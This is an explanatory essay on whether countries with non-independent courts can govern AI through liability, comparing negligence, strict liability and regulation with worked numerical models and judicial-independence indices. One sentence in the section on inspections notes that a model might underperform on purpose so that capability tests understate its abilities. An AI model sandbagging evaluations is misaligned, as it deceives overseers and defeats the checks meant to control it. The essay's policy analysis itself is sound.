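# AI liability in countries whose courts are not independent

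## What liability asks of a court

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused, enforced after the harm occurs. A company whose AI system injures someone, for example, may owe that person money. Many proposals for governing AI depend on liability, because a firm that expects to pay for injuries has a reason to prevent them. But injured people get paid only if courts accept their claims, decide them on their merits and collect what the loser owes. In some countries, judges answer to the government, to powerful litigants or to local officials. A dependent court is one that lacks independence in practice, even if the constitution guarantees it. Whether a country with dependent courts can base AI governance on liability depends on how much its liability system relies on judges.

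### One injury under different rules

Suppose a hospital uses an AI triage tool that ranks how urgently patients need care based on their symptoms. A woman comes in with nausea and jaw pain. The tool gives her a low rank, a nurse sends her home, and that night she has a heart attack that leaves her unable to work. The firm that built the tool is the developer, and the hospital that used it is the deployer.

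The woman can sue the developer or the hospital in tort, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Under the ordinary rule, negligence, the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The developer may have been negligent if it trained its tool mostly on men's records and never checked how well it worked for women, and the hospital if it knew of earlier mistakes and changed nothing. American courts judge such conduct by precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and industry customs, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), which analyzes how tort law applies to developers of the most capable AI models. A developer that skipped a test all its competitors run would struggle to show that it took reasonable care. Obeying every regulation would be good evidence of care, but under the usual rule it would not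 guarantee that the developer wins.

Strict liability makes defendants liable for harm they cause, even if they were careful. The woman must still show that the tool's ranking led to her injury, but not that the developer trained or tested the tool carelessly. Courts in the United States apply strict liability to a short list of abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI development could conceivably join the list, though courts are slow to add to it. A triage tool is a much less likely candidate.

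Product liability covers harm from defective products. The woman could argue that the design was defective because a safer version would have sent women with her symptoms to a doctor, or that the developer failed to warn the hospital that the tool was less accurate for women. In American states, product liability is a mixture of strict liability and rules closer to negligence, though lawyers often describe it as strict. It is also unsettled whether software counts as a product. In 2024 the few relevant decisions mostly went against treating software as a product unless it was inside a physical object. That has begun to shift. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* cites *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a court let a product liability claim go ahead against the developer of a chatbot.

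If a doctor had given the woman the same advice, she could have sued for malpractice. The security technologist Bruce Schneier argues that the same should hold when software replaces the doctor, because otherwise employers would have a reason to use machines to avoid responsibility. In *AI and Liability* (2026), he points to two decisions on simpler facts. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada to a discount that its chatbot had promised, although the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. In June 2026, a German court found Google liable for its AI-written search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check for themselves.

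A successful claim serves two aims, compensation and deterrence. The woman gets money for her treatment and lost earnings, and the developer, foreseeing such claims, tests its next tool on women before selling it. A substitute for liability may serve only one of these aims. A public fund financed by taxpayers could pay the woman promptly without changing the developer's behaviour, while a fine could deter the developer but leave her with nothing.

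### The case for governing AI by liability

The argument for liability is that developers and their customers get most of the benefit of more capable AI, while people who had no say in the matter bear most of the risk. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and liability makes the firm that caused it pay. In *The limits of liability* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that this externality is the main market failure in AI risk and that liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance.

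Liability also demands little foresight from the state. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI capabilities grow fast but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits leaves people exposed. A liability rule avoids part of this dilemma because no official has to know in advance that, say, a triage tool will misread jaw pain in women. The developer, which knows the tool best, chooses the precautions, and a court examines that choice only if somebody gets hurt. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026, covered in Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm similarly praised judge-made law for its ability to fit old principles to new situations. He also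 urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also argue that industry lobbyists can influence a single regulator more easily than many courts in different states. They concede that rich companies can still influence tort law, partly by lobbying for statutes that limit it. The argument is much weaker in a country whose courts are not independent. Where one ministry or ruling party controls the careers of all the judges, companies can influence every court by lobbying that one body, and the courts may even be easier to influence than a regulator.

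Experts disagree about how much to rely on liability, even where courts are good. Weil would make it the main tool, while van der Merwe and colleagues see it as a supplement and would choose regulation if they had to choose. They largely agree about its gaps. Liability does little about election interference or a polluted information environment, because no single victim has a clear claim. It also becomes less effective when a harm is so large that the damages would exceed everything the company owns. For such harms, Weil proposes punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the claimant's actual loss, in smaller near-miss cases that stem from the same risk. This would be hard for a judge, who would have to punish a firm for a catastrophe that has not happened. Weil also warns that governments are often immune from suit, and that officials respond more to political incentives than to the prospect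 of paying damages.

### From injury to payment

Between the woman's heart attack and any payment lie seven steps, and her claim has to survive all of them.

Somebody must notice the harm and learn that AI was involved. A patient knows she had a heart attack, but she may think that the nurse made the judgement and never hear about the software. Van der Merwe and colleagues give a similar example from fraud, in which a bank customer never finds out that a criminal used AI to steal their login.

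To trace the injury to the system, her lawyer must then show what rank the tool gave her, that the nurse relied on it, and that prompt treatment would have prevented the injury. Several firms may have worked on the tool, including one that adapted a general model for hospitals. Some AI systems also change after release, which UIC Law Library lists among the obstacles to treating them as ordinary products with a fixed design. The version that ranked her may no longer exist by the time she sues.

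Next, a court must accept the claim, which means registering it and agreeing that the law recognises it. Even independent courts turn away whole types of claims. Some American courts have refused to hold gun manufacturers liable for foreseeable misuse of their products, partly on the ground that such suits would be bad for society.

The developer being sued holds most of the evidence, including the training data, test results and logs, so the court must be able to make it hand them over, and somebody must be able to interpret them. Judges and juries may lack the expertise, and the experts who could help them often have close professional and social ties to AI companies. Negligence law can also reduce the evidence available, because a firm that fears a lawsuit has a reason not to investigate or write down what might go wrong.

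A judge or jury then decides the case, and the decision depends heavily on flexible standards such as reasonable care and foreseeability. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because holding the defendant liable seems unfair. A judge who has been told how to rule can use the same flexibility to write a plausible judgment for the wrong side. Strict liability leaves less room for this because the court does not have to decide whether the defendant took reasonable care, although it must still decide causation and the size of the award.

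If the plaintiff wins, the award must stand on appeal, and then she must collect it. A case can take several years, sometimes decades, to get from filing to final judgment. A defendant is judgment-proof if it has too little money to pay what it owes, or if its money is out of the court's reach. A foreign developer with no substantial assets in the country may be judgment-proof there however rich it is at home, so Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's liability judgments.

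These steps depend on a court's independence and its capacity. Judicial independence means that judges decide cases without direction, reward or punishment from government or litigants. Judicial capacity is the staff, skill, time and enforcement powers a court has, whether or not it is independent.

| Step | Where independence matters | What capacity it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | Hardly at all, since no judge has a role yet | Little from the court; good hospital records matter more |
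| Trace it to the system | Only if a judge must order the hospital to release records | Experts whom the claimant can find and afford |
| Get the claim accepted | Clerks or judges may refuse a suit against a state hospital or a favoured firm | Enough staff, and fees that injured people can pay |
| Prove it | A judge may decline to order disclosure, or appoint a friendly expert | Power to punish a firm that withholds evidence, and skill to read it |
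| Win the decision | A judge may follow an instruction or take a bribe | Time and technical training |
| Hold it on appeal | A higher court may reverse the award on request | A short queue |
| Collect the money | Enforcement officers may leave a well-connected debtor alone | Officers, asset registers, and assets within reach |

A country's courts can be independent without having the capacity to handle cases promptly, or have that capacity without being independent. An independent court with a ten-year queue is little use to a claimant who cannot work. A dependent court may handle thousands of routine traffic claims quickly and fairly, because nobody powerful cares who wins them, and still give in to pressure when the defendant supplies software to the health ministry. Money and training can build capacity, but independence requires whoever controls the judges to give up that control.

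Firms anticipate how claims will fare, and liability deters them only as far as they expect to pay. Suppose an injury costs the victim €500,000, and a claim that reaches any of the seven steps has an 80 per cent chance of surviving it. The chance of payment is 0.8 to the seventh power, or about 21 per cent, so the developer expects to pay about €105,000. A precaution that would prevent the injury for €200,000 is well worth it to society, but the firm would lose money by taking it. If the chance of an honest decision falls to 10 per cent and the other steps stay the same, the expected payment drops to about €13,000. Even if the other six steps worked perfectly, it would rise only to €50,000. The figures are invented, but in any such chain, good performance at six steps cannot make up for a step that almost always fails. Settlement offers fall for the same reason, since a firm has little reason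 to offer much to someone who would lose in court. Most viable tort claims settle before judgment, so this affects most victims with a viable claim.

### AI liability law in late 2026

The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate on 22 October 2026 in which the European Parliament split over reviving it. Socialists and Greens want AI firms to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member from Sweden, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, is already a full rulebook. Regardless of whether the proposal is revived, the EU's revised product liability directive will apply to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI,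 as a product, and national courts will hear the claims.

The US administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that making creators liable is the best guarantee of safety (Stanciuc 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But the law may not be ready. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland 2026) found few precedents on whether the developer or the deployer pays when an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, does damage. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for such an agent.

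U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further. It would make developers liable even if they took reasonable care, and would make it easier for third parties to sue (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and plan more bills of this kind, but the bills are unlikely to become law while President Trump can veto them (Claims Journal, 2026, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress*).

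The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill by Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, comes closest to removing the obstacles a victim faces at the various steps of a claim. The Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, describes its provisions. A victim would have four years to sue from when she discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, which helps people who learn late that AI was involved. Contract terms that waive her rights would be void. Foreign developers would have to name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the hospital would be liable in its place and could try to recover the money from the developer afterwards.

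A legislature elsewhere could copy all of these clauses, but each would still need a judge willing to apply it against a defendant with friends in government. Which steps of a claim fail when judges are not independent, and can anything replace them?

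## When liability beats regulation, and when neither works

A country whose courts give in to pressure can instead use ex ante regulation, meaning rules that officials enforce before harm occurs, such as licences, inspections and mandatory tests. It gains nothing by switching, though, if firms that can bribe judges can also bribe inspectors. *The Rise of the Regulatory State* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) presents a mathematical model of when switching helps. The paper argues that the United States moved control of railways, food and medicines from courts to agencies between 1887 and 1917 because rich firms had learned to escape legal penalties through bribery, intimidation, political pressure or delay.

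### Why the size of the penalty matters

In the model, a firm decides whether to take a precaution. Suppose the developer of the hospital triage tool can test each update on patient records before releasing it. Testing costs C times the firm's size, S. An accident is a faulty update that sends home many patients who needed treatment. Its probability is P1 without the tests and a lower P2 with them. For some developers, the probability is the same whether or not they test, because their accidents have other causes, such as nurses mistyping symptoms.

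A rule meant to make developers test must carry a penalty large enough to make testing cheaper than skipping it. Under regulation, an inspector notices missing tests with probability p and imposes a fine. A developer that skips the tests expects to pay p times the fine, so if testing costs C per unit of size, the fine must be at least C/p per unit.

Under negligence, a developer that skips the tests pays a penalty only if an accident follows, which happens with probability P1. Its expected payment is P1 times the penalty. If the tests cost C, the penalty must therefore be at least C/P1, or the developer will save money on average by skipping them.

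Under strict liability, testing lowers the developer's chance of paying the penalty from P1 to P2 but not to zero, so it saves an average of (P1−P2) times the penalty. If testing costs C, the penalty must be at least C/(P1−P2) to make testing worthwhile, which is always more than negligence requires. Regulation requires the smallest penalty if, as Glaeser and Shleifer assume, an inspector is more likely to notice a missing precaution than the missing precaution is to cause an accident.

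These differences matter because firms have reason to escape large penalties. Judges and inspectors get something out of enforcing the law, such as a good reputation or a clear conscience, but they give up if a firm puts enough pressure on them. The firm can smear them, complain to their superiors, drag out the case or fund their political opponents. X is what it costs the firm to apply enough pressure. A firm that faces a penalty above X spends X to escape it, so it never pays more than X, however large the statutory fine. A rule can therefore make firms careful only if the penalty needed to do so is no larger than X.

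### A worked example

Suppose the firm's size is 1 and the tests cost $10 million. For half of firms, testing cuts the chance of an accident from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, and for the rest the chance is 5 per cent either way. An accident does $500 million of harm, and an inspector notices missing tests half the time. The smallest penalties that would lead the first group to test are $20 million under regulation (10/0.5), $100 million under negligence (10/0.1) and $125 million under strict liability (10/0.08).

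| Cost of escaping a penalty (X) | Regulation | Negligence | Strict liability | Lowest average cost per firm, tests plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15m | Fails | Fails | Fails | $37.5m |
| $60m | Works | Fails | Fails | $27.5m |
| $110m | Works | Works | Fails | $22.5m |
| $130m | Works | Works | Works | $22.5m |

If X is $15 million, a firm caught without tests loses at most $15 million. Inspectors catch it only half the time, so skipping the tests costs it at most $7.5 million on average. Running them costs $10 million, so the firm skips them. The government does best with no rule, because a rule would add the cost of bribes without reducing accidents.

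If X is $60 million, inspectors can impose any fine from $20 million to $60 million, and every firm tests, including the half that gain nothing from it, because inspectors cannot tell which firms those are. The useful tests save more than the useless ones cost only if an accident does more than $250 million of harm.

If X is $110 million, negligence works too, without wasting money on unnecessary tests. A firm that benefits from testing faces a 10 per cent chance of paying $110 million, or $11 million on average, so it spends the $10 million to test. A firm that does not benefit faces only a 5 per cent chance, or $5.5 million on average, so it does not test. Strict liability still fails, because testing would save a firm at most 8 per cent of $110 million, or $8.8 million, which is less than the test costs.

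At $130 million, strict liability also works. It requires the largest penalty, so it is the first rule to fail as escaping the penalty gets cheaper.

The harm is $500 million, more than X in every row. If X is $130 million and a court awards the victims their full loss, the firm still runs the tests, because having to spend $130 million to escape liability deters it as much as a fine of that size would. If an accident happens anyway, the firm spends the money to escape liability and the victims get nothing. They could collect only if the court limited the award to $130 million, about a quarter of their loss. Courts can therefore deter firms even when they can't compensate victims fully.

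### Larger firms and rarer accidents

If the firm is ten times as large and X is unchanged, the tests cost $100 million and the penalties needed rise to $200 million, $1 billion and $1.25 billion. None of the rules works at any X in the table. A country where X is $130 million can use strict liability against the original firm, but once the firm is 6.5 times as large, even an inspector's fine is worth escaping.

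Glaeser and Shleifer think this happened in the United States after the Civil War, when firms grew enormously while judges cost about as much to corrupt as before. By 1888 a modest Boston railway had three times as many employees as the state of Massachusetts. Injured people did badly in court. The families of workers killed in industrial accidents received about eight months' pay on average, and about 40 per cent of them received nothing. Even a small claim could be worth fighting by corrupt means, because a firm that lost one case exposed itself to every similar claim. A developer that sells one triage tool to hundreds of hospitals faces the same risk.

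The price of a favourable ruling does not always stay the same as firms grow. If both sides are rich, each can bribe the judge, and the price rises with the stakes. This might happen in a dispute between a large developer and a large hospital chain. A patient does not have the money to bid against the developer.

Rare accidents make liability harder still. Suppose the original firm has a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident without tests and a 0.02 per cent chance with them, while firms whose risk the tests do not reduce have a 0.05 per cent chance. The penalty must now be $10 billion under negligence and $12.5 billion under strict liability. Few developers could pay that, and any that could would have an enormous incentive to corrupt the court. The regulatory fine is still $20 million, because an inspector can find missing tests without waiting for an accident. Regulation is worth its cost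 if an accident would do more than $25 billion of harm. Between $12.5 billion and $25 billion, tests are worthwhile for the firms that benefit, but making every firm run them costs more than it saves.

Penalties also have to be larger if some victims never get to court. If only one in five gets there, the negligence penalty in the first example rises from $100 million to $500 million. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that a state can save on enforcement by catching few offenders and punishing them severely. Glaeser and Shleifer reply that severe punishments mostly give offenders a reason to corrupt the courts. Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses has the same weakness because it depends on very large awards.

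### Knowledge, assets and the chance of a lawsuit

Even honest courts have trouble deterring some kinds of harm. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) lists four things that decide whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether it might never be sued, and how much each system costs to run.

Knowledge usually favours liability, since a developer knows its own tool better than a ministry does. Liability is also often cheaper to run, because courts act only when somebody sues, while inspectors must also visit firms that would never have hurt anyone. The other two criteria favour regulation, because the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter a firm that cannot pay damages or one whose victims never trace their injuries to it.

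Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, gives a formula for how liability affects a firm's decision to take care. The firm compares the cost of care with the chance of an accident multiplied by q × min(h, y), where q is the probability that victims sue, h is the harm and y is what the firm owns. If the harm is $500 million, the firm owns $200 million and victims sue half the time, the firm behaves as if an accident would cost it $100 million. Shavell assumed that a court which hears a claim makes the firm pay as much as it can. If the firm can instead subvert justice at a cost of X, the formula becomes q × min(h, y, X). With X at $60 million, the firm behaves as if the same accident would cost it only $30 million.

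The regulator in Shavell's model cannot tell how dangerous each firm is, so it sets one standard to suit the average firm, which is too strict for safe firms and too lax for dangerous ones. Shavell therefore usually prefers to combine regulation with liability. Regulation sets a minimum, and the prospect of being sued pushes the most dangerous firms to do more. Glaeser and Shleifer (2003), in the published version of *The Rise of the Regulatory State*, also considered a combination. But when firms are very unlikely to pay damages, liability adds nothing to Shavell's regulatory standard. Where firms can buy court decisions, liability can do harm, because firms spend money on corrupting judges they would otherwise have left alone.

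For AI, some criteria favor liability and others favor regulation. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that rules written in advance cannot reliably anticipate harms that appear only once people use a system. One remedy it discusses is to presume that a system was defective unless the developer proves otherwise, but this would help claimants only where judges apply the presumption. In its review of the case for regulating in advance, *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) quotes a comment that AI harms may stay hidden for years, and hidden harms lead to few lawsuits.

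The answer also depends on which activity the law is meant to control. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds tort reasonably well suited to harms that people cause by using AI, but much weaker for governing the development of the most capable models. Governing development through tort would require judges and juries to decide how much care a developer owed to people whom its customers later harmed. The triage tool is an easier case because its harms are fairly common, fall on identifiable patients, and are mostly small enough for the developer to compensate.

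### Can an inspector spot the missing precaution?

Regulation can work with small fines only if inspectors usually notice when a precaution is missing. In the first example, if inspectors noticed missing tests 5 per cent of the time instead of 50, the fine would have to be $200 million, twice the negligence penalty. Glaeser and Shleifer had in mind rules that anyone can check, such as a requirement that a factory have safety equipment.

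Inspectors can check some AI precautions, such as whether the developer tested a triage tool on women, whether the hospital keeps logs, and whether a nurse reviews every patient the tool ranks as low priority. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes several levels of audit for the leading AI companies. By its account, a less demanding audit could find sloppy safety work, weak basic security, and gaps between a company's stated policy and what it does, while a deeper one could find most deliberate concealment. The highest level would include short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that *Frontier AI Auditing* describes this level as not yet feasible. That paper also rates ordinary inspections of data centres as feasible now, though labour-intensive.

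Precautions against dangerous abilities are much harder to check. An inspector can confirm that a developer ran a test, but the test will understate a model's abilities if the model underperforms on purpose. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that it may be impossible to prove such tests reliable for sufficiently advanced systems. *Position* (2026) compares the access needed to gather the evidence a rule requires with the access outside evaluators usually get, and argues that behavioural tests cannot verify some of the safety claims that rules now demand.

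Vague rules also make corruption easier. The EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its abilities and limits, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that the Act does not specify well how much they must understand. An inspector who takes bribes can pass almost anyone under such a rule. A rule that a nurse must review every low ranking gives a corrupt inspector much less discretion.

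For rare disasters, though, even a poor inspector may do better than a court. An inspector who noticed only one missing precaution in a hundred would need a fine of $1 billion to deter firms in the rare-accident example, a tenth of the negligence penalty. That would still exceed X in many places. Inspection also requires somebody to know which precautions work. If testing helped only one firm in five, compulsory tests in the first example would be worth their cost only if the harm exceeded $625 million. At $500 million, the government would do better to require nothing.

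### Regulators and their critics

*Efficient Regulation* (Shleifer, 2010) extended the argument into the enforcement theory of regulation. Shleifer wrote that economists who trust courts to deal with harm assume that facts are cheap to establish and that judges are hard-working, knowledgeable and impartial. He doubted all of this. Regulators can use checklists instead of long disputes over facts, they can specialise, and their superiors can reward them for finding violations. But he did not claim that regulators are always better. They may serve the government's political aims. Industry may also capture them, meaning that they come to serve the firms they oversee, more easily than it captures judges, who have no long-term relationship with those firms.

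In *Shleifer's Failure*, a review of the book in which Shleifer collected this work, the legal scholar Jonathan Klick (2013) argued that every weakness of judges is also a weakness of regulators. He asked why industrialists, if they could dominate the courts in 1900, could not also dominate the agencies. He also doubted that clear rules prevent bias, citing a study which found that traffic police fined out-of-town drivers more often, especially when local budgets were tight. In his own research with Eric Helland on American insurance, regulation did not take the place of class actions.

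Part of this criticism misreads Glaeser and Shleifer's model, which does not assume that regulators are harder to corrupt than judges. It gives both the same X, and regulation does better because its penalties are smaller. In the first example, regulation needs an X of $20 million and negligence needs $100 million, so a regulator could cost a fifth as much to corrupt as a judge and still succeed. In the rare-accident example, the ratio is 500 to one. Klick's insurance evidence also comes from a country with fairly independent courts, and he acknowledges that things may be different elsewhere.

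The critics have a stronger case when regulators have more power than they do in the model. A firm has little reason to risk a scandal to avoid a $20 million fine. But a regulator who can refuse a licence controls everything the firm hopes to earn in that market. If that is $300 million, the firm has as much reason to corrupt the regulator as to corrupt a judge in a $300 million lawsuit. Shleifer himself cites research, covering 85 countries, that linked rules for starting a business more with corruption and poor government than with efficiency.

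The argument also depends on when the firm pays for its influence. Glaeser and Shleifer compare X with the penalty itself, which makes sense if the firm spends X only once it faces a penalty, as when it bribes the judge in a particular case. But their working paper also describes X as an investment the firm makes before any accident. A firm that has put a minister's brother on its board has spent the money whether or not anything goes wrong, so it compares X with the cost of being careful. In both examples, regulation and negligence would then work whenever X was above $10 million, and strict liability whenever it was above $12.5 million. The advantage of regulation almost disappears, even for rare disasters. Lasting influence is also easier to build with a regulator, who deals with the same few firms every year, than with a judge who sees a firm once.

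AI regulators may be especially easy to capture because, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the technology changes quickly, companies know far more than officials, and a few firms hold most of the resources. Some proposals, such as one by Hadfield and Clark described in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, would have government-licensed private verifiers do the checking. A firm could then try to influence the verifier or whoever licenses it.

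Evidence from outside the United States is thin and mixed. In the 1990s the Czech Republic left its stock market largely to the courts, and fraud spread until the market collapsed. Poland, with a similar income per head, set up an independent securities commission with strict rules, and its market grew quickly. Glaeser and Shleifer present this comparison as support for regulation, though the two countries differ in many ways besides their regulators. They also describe Russia's anti-monopoly commission, founded in 1992, which could not stand up to the large enterprises it was meant to control. Instead it drew up lists of small firms such as bakeries, whose owners often paid bribes to get off them. *Regulation, competition, and the social control of business*, a critique of Shleifer's theory, concludes that neither courts nor regulators are better in general, and that much depends on whether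 power is centralised and whether anyone can contest a decision. The Polish and Russian cases fit that conclusion better than they fit a general preference for regulators.

### When the state directs the judge

In the model, a private firm puts pressure on an official who would otherwise enforce the law. In many countries the pressure comes from the government. Suppose the health ministry has bought the triage tool and does not want a scandal. A judge who rules against the developer may lose her job, so she has a reason not to enforce the law even if the developer never contacts her. X is then zero, and no penalty works. If the same ministry runs the inspectorate, regulation fails for the same reason. The ability of superiors to steer regulators, which Shleifer counted as an advantage, lets the ministry protect the developer.

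A developer that the government dislikes may have to pay whether or not it was careful. A penalty encourages care only if careful firms are less likely to pay it. A foreign company that expects a fine whenever relations with its home country worsen cannot avoid the fine by testing its product, and may leave the market.

It therefore matters whether the people who control the judges also control the inspectors. If local officials choose the judges and protect a local employer, that employer may find it much harder to influence an inspector who answers to the capital. If one ruling party controls both judges and inspectors, moving from courts to inspectors helps only where the party wants the rule enforced. Sometimes it will. For example, deaths in public hospitals embarrass governments, which can order the officials they control to look for missing tests.

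Even a court that is not independent can help a regulator in such a case. Glaeser and Shleifer note that a defendant has more trouble subverting a court when a powerful agency brings the case than when an injured individual does. A judge who would not dare to rule for the patient may readily uphold the ministry's fine. The fine gives the developer a reason to test its next update, but the patient gets no compensation.

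## How to judge whether a country's courts can carry liability

The same court may decide routine disputes fairly and still give in to a powerful defendant. A government that wants to govern AI through liability therefore needs to know how its courts would treat the claims AI is likely to cause. It can first read the published indices, then work out who has power over the judges, and then go through the likely cases one at a time.

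### Start with the civil justice scores

The World Justice Project's *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025* (2025) scores 143 countries from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The overall score averages eight factors, including order and security, which covers crime and armed conflict and reveals little about judges. Brazil and Vietnam both scored 0.50 overall in 2025, although Brazil changes its government by election and Vietnam has a single ruling party. The civil justice factor, and especially its seven sub-scores, is more useful than the overall score.

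| Sub-score | What it measures | Where it matters in a claim |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1 Access | Whether people know their remedies, can afford a lawyer, and can reach a court without unreasonable fees or hurdles | Bringing the claim |
| 7.2 Discrimination | Whether civil courts treat people differently because of income, sex, ethnicity or religion, for example | Every stage in court |
| 7.3 Corruption | Bribery and improper influence by private interests | Evidence, decision, appeal |
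| 7.4 Government influence | Improper influence by the government or politicians | Evidence, decision, appeal |
| 7.5 Delay | Whether proceedings and judgments take unreasonably long | Whether the claimant can afford to wait |
| 7.6 Enforcement | Whether judgments take effect, and how quickly | Collecting the money |
| 7.7 Alternatives to court | Whether mediation and arbitration are affordable, impartial and effective | Settling without a trial |

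The lowest sub-score matters more than the average, because a claim has to get through every step. Suppose one country scores 0.61 on all seven sub-scores, and another scores 0.7 on six and 0.1 on enforcement. Both average 0.61, but in the second country a patient could win her case and never collect the damages.

Two sub-scores from other parts of the index are also useful. Sub-score 1.2 measures whether the judiciary can check the government in practice. Sub-score 2.2 measures whether judges take bribes and whether the government, private interests or criminal organisations influence their rulings, so a poor score could reflect any of these problems.

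The latest edition came out on 21 October 2026. Overall scores fell in 62 per cent of countries, compared with 68 per cent the year before, according to Libertad Digital's *El 62 % de países del mundo sufre un deterioro* (2026). The courts' ability to limit the government fell in 63 per cent. Rzeczpospolita's *Recesja praworządności trwa. Polska wyłamuje się z globalnego trendu* (2026) reports that pressure from the executive weakened civil justice in 64 per cent of countries, while access to civil justice improved in about half. A country's average civil justice score could therefore hold steady while its courts became easier to access but less independent.

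The trend in a country's score matters as much as its current level, because a law passed in 2027 may not produce a final judgment until the 2030s. *México cae al lugar 125 de 143 países del mundo* (Trujillo Pérez, 2026) reports that Mexico's score fell by 2.8 per cent in 2025 and another 2.7 per cent in 2026, leaving it 125th of 143 countries. Poland's score has risen by 4.22 per cent since 2023, the largest three-year gain in the world.

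### How much evidence is behind a score

The scores combine two kinds of survey. Every year, lawyers and academics in each country answer questionnaires, some of which describe a detailed hypothetical case and ask what would happen. Every few years, a polling company asks members of the public about their experiences and opinions. Sub-scores that draw on both kinds usually weight them equally.

Neither survey is large. The World Justice Project's *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025 Methodology* (2025) gives an average of about 29 expert responses per country, across four questionnaires on civil and commercial law, criminal justice, labour law and public health. If responses were split evenly, about seven people per country answered the questionnaire on civil and commercial law. In the 2026 edition, total expert responses fell from 4,100 to 3,400, or about 24 per country.

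Some of the household polls behind the World Justice Project's index are old. For China, the 2025 edition relied on interviews with 508 people in Shanghai, Beijing and Guangzhou in 2018. The organization also reminds returning experts of the answers they gave the year before, which reduces random swings but may make scores slow to change when a government suddenly replaces its judges. It advises people to use the index alongside other evidence, and acknowledges that estimates are less precise where it has few experts.

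Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project based at the University of Gothenburg, asks its country experts narrower questions. It asks how often the high court and the lower courts rule as the government wishes in cases that matter to the government, whatever the judges think of the law. The lower courts are where a claim over an AI system would begin. V-Dem also asks how often the government complies with important rulings it dislikes, which a claimant needs to know before suing a state hospital, and has a separate question about bribes. Several experts answer each question on a scale, and a statistical model combines their answers, adjusting for how harshly each expert marks.

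In 2003, the economists Lars Feld and Stefan Voigt published two indicators of judicial independence that concentrate on a country's highest court. The de jure indicator scores the law on paper, including how judges are appointed, how long their terms last and whether they can serve again. The de facto indicator scores what happens in practice, including how long judges actually stay, whether any lost their posts early, and whether their pay and the court's budget kept their value. Feld and Voigt found that economies grew faster in countries with more de facto independence, while de jure independence made no clear difference. In a later study of EU members, Jerg Gutmann and Voigt found that countries with stronger protections on paper tended to have less independence in practice. An assessor should therefore treat constitutional protections as very weak evidence that courts are independent.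 If the de jure score is high and the de facto score is low, writing more guarantees into an AI law is unlikely to help.

### How far the indices agree

The indices tend to agree on the direction of change. The Atlantic Council's *2026 Freedom and Prosperity Indexes* (2026), which cover 171 countries, also show a sharp decline in the rule of law since 2020. This agreement is partly reassuring, but experts who read the same news and know the same colleagues may make the same mistakes.

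The indexes agree less about how good any one country's courts are, because each also measures things other than judges. The World Justice Project's 2025 edition ranked China 92nd of 143, while the International Property Rights Index ranks it 62nd of 126, partly because China does well on intellectual property. The indexes agree more about judges alone. On a scale of 0 to 10, the International Property Rights Index gives China 4.906 overall but only 1.728 for judicial independence. The World Justice Project (2024) ranked China 70th of 142 on civil justice and 132nd on constraints on government. In both, China does worst where courts have to rule against the state.

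When two indices conflict, the assessor should compare what they measure before averaging their scores. V-Dem's main questions about independence concern cases that matter to the government, while the World Justice Project's household polls mostly reach people with ordinary problems. A country that scores badly on V-Dem and tolerably on the World Justice Project's polls may have courts that are fair in ordinary cases but not in those that matter to the government.

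Surveys of lawyers can add detail, but rarely enough to grade a country's courts. The International Bar Association's *The rule of law backsliding survey report* (2026), for example, had 326 responses from more than 64 countries, an average of about five per country. An assessor will learn more by interviewing ten local lawyers who regularly sue companies.

### Who has power over the judges

Those lawyers can help identify whom the judges fear or are indebted to. No index shows this well, and it determines which AI claims will fail.

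A government that directs judges usually does so through their careers. A ministry or ruling party decides who gets promoted, transferred or dismissed, and judges learn what it wants without being told directly. This harms claims against state hospitals, the police and politically connected companies. Sub-scores 1.2 and 7.4 and V-Dem's questions measure this kind of dependence best.

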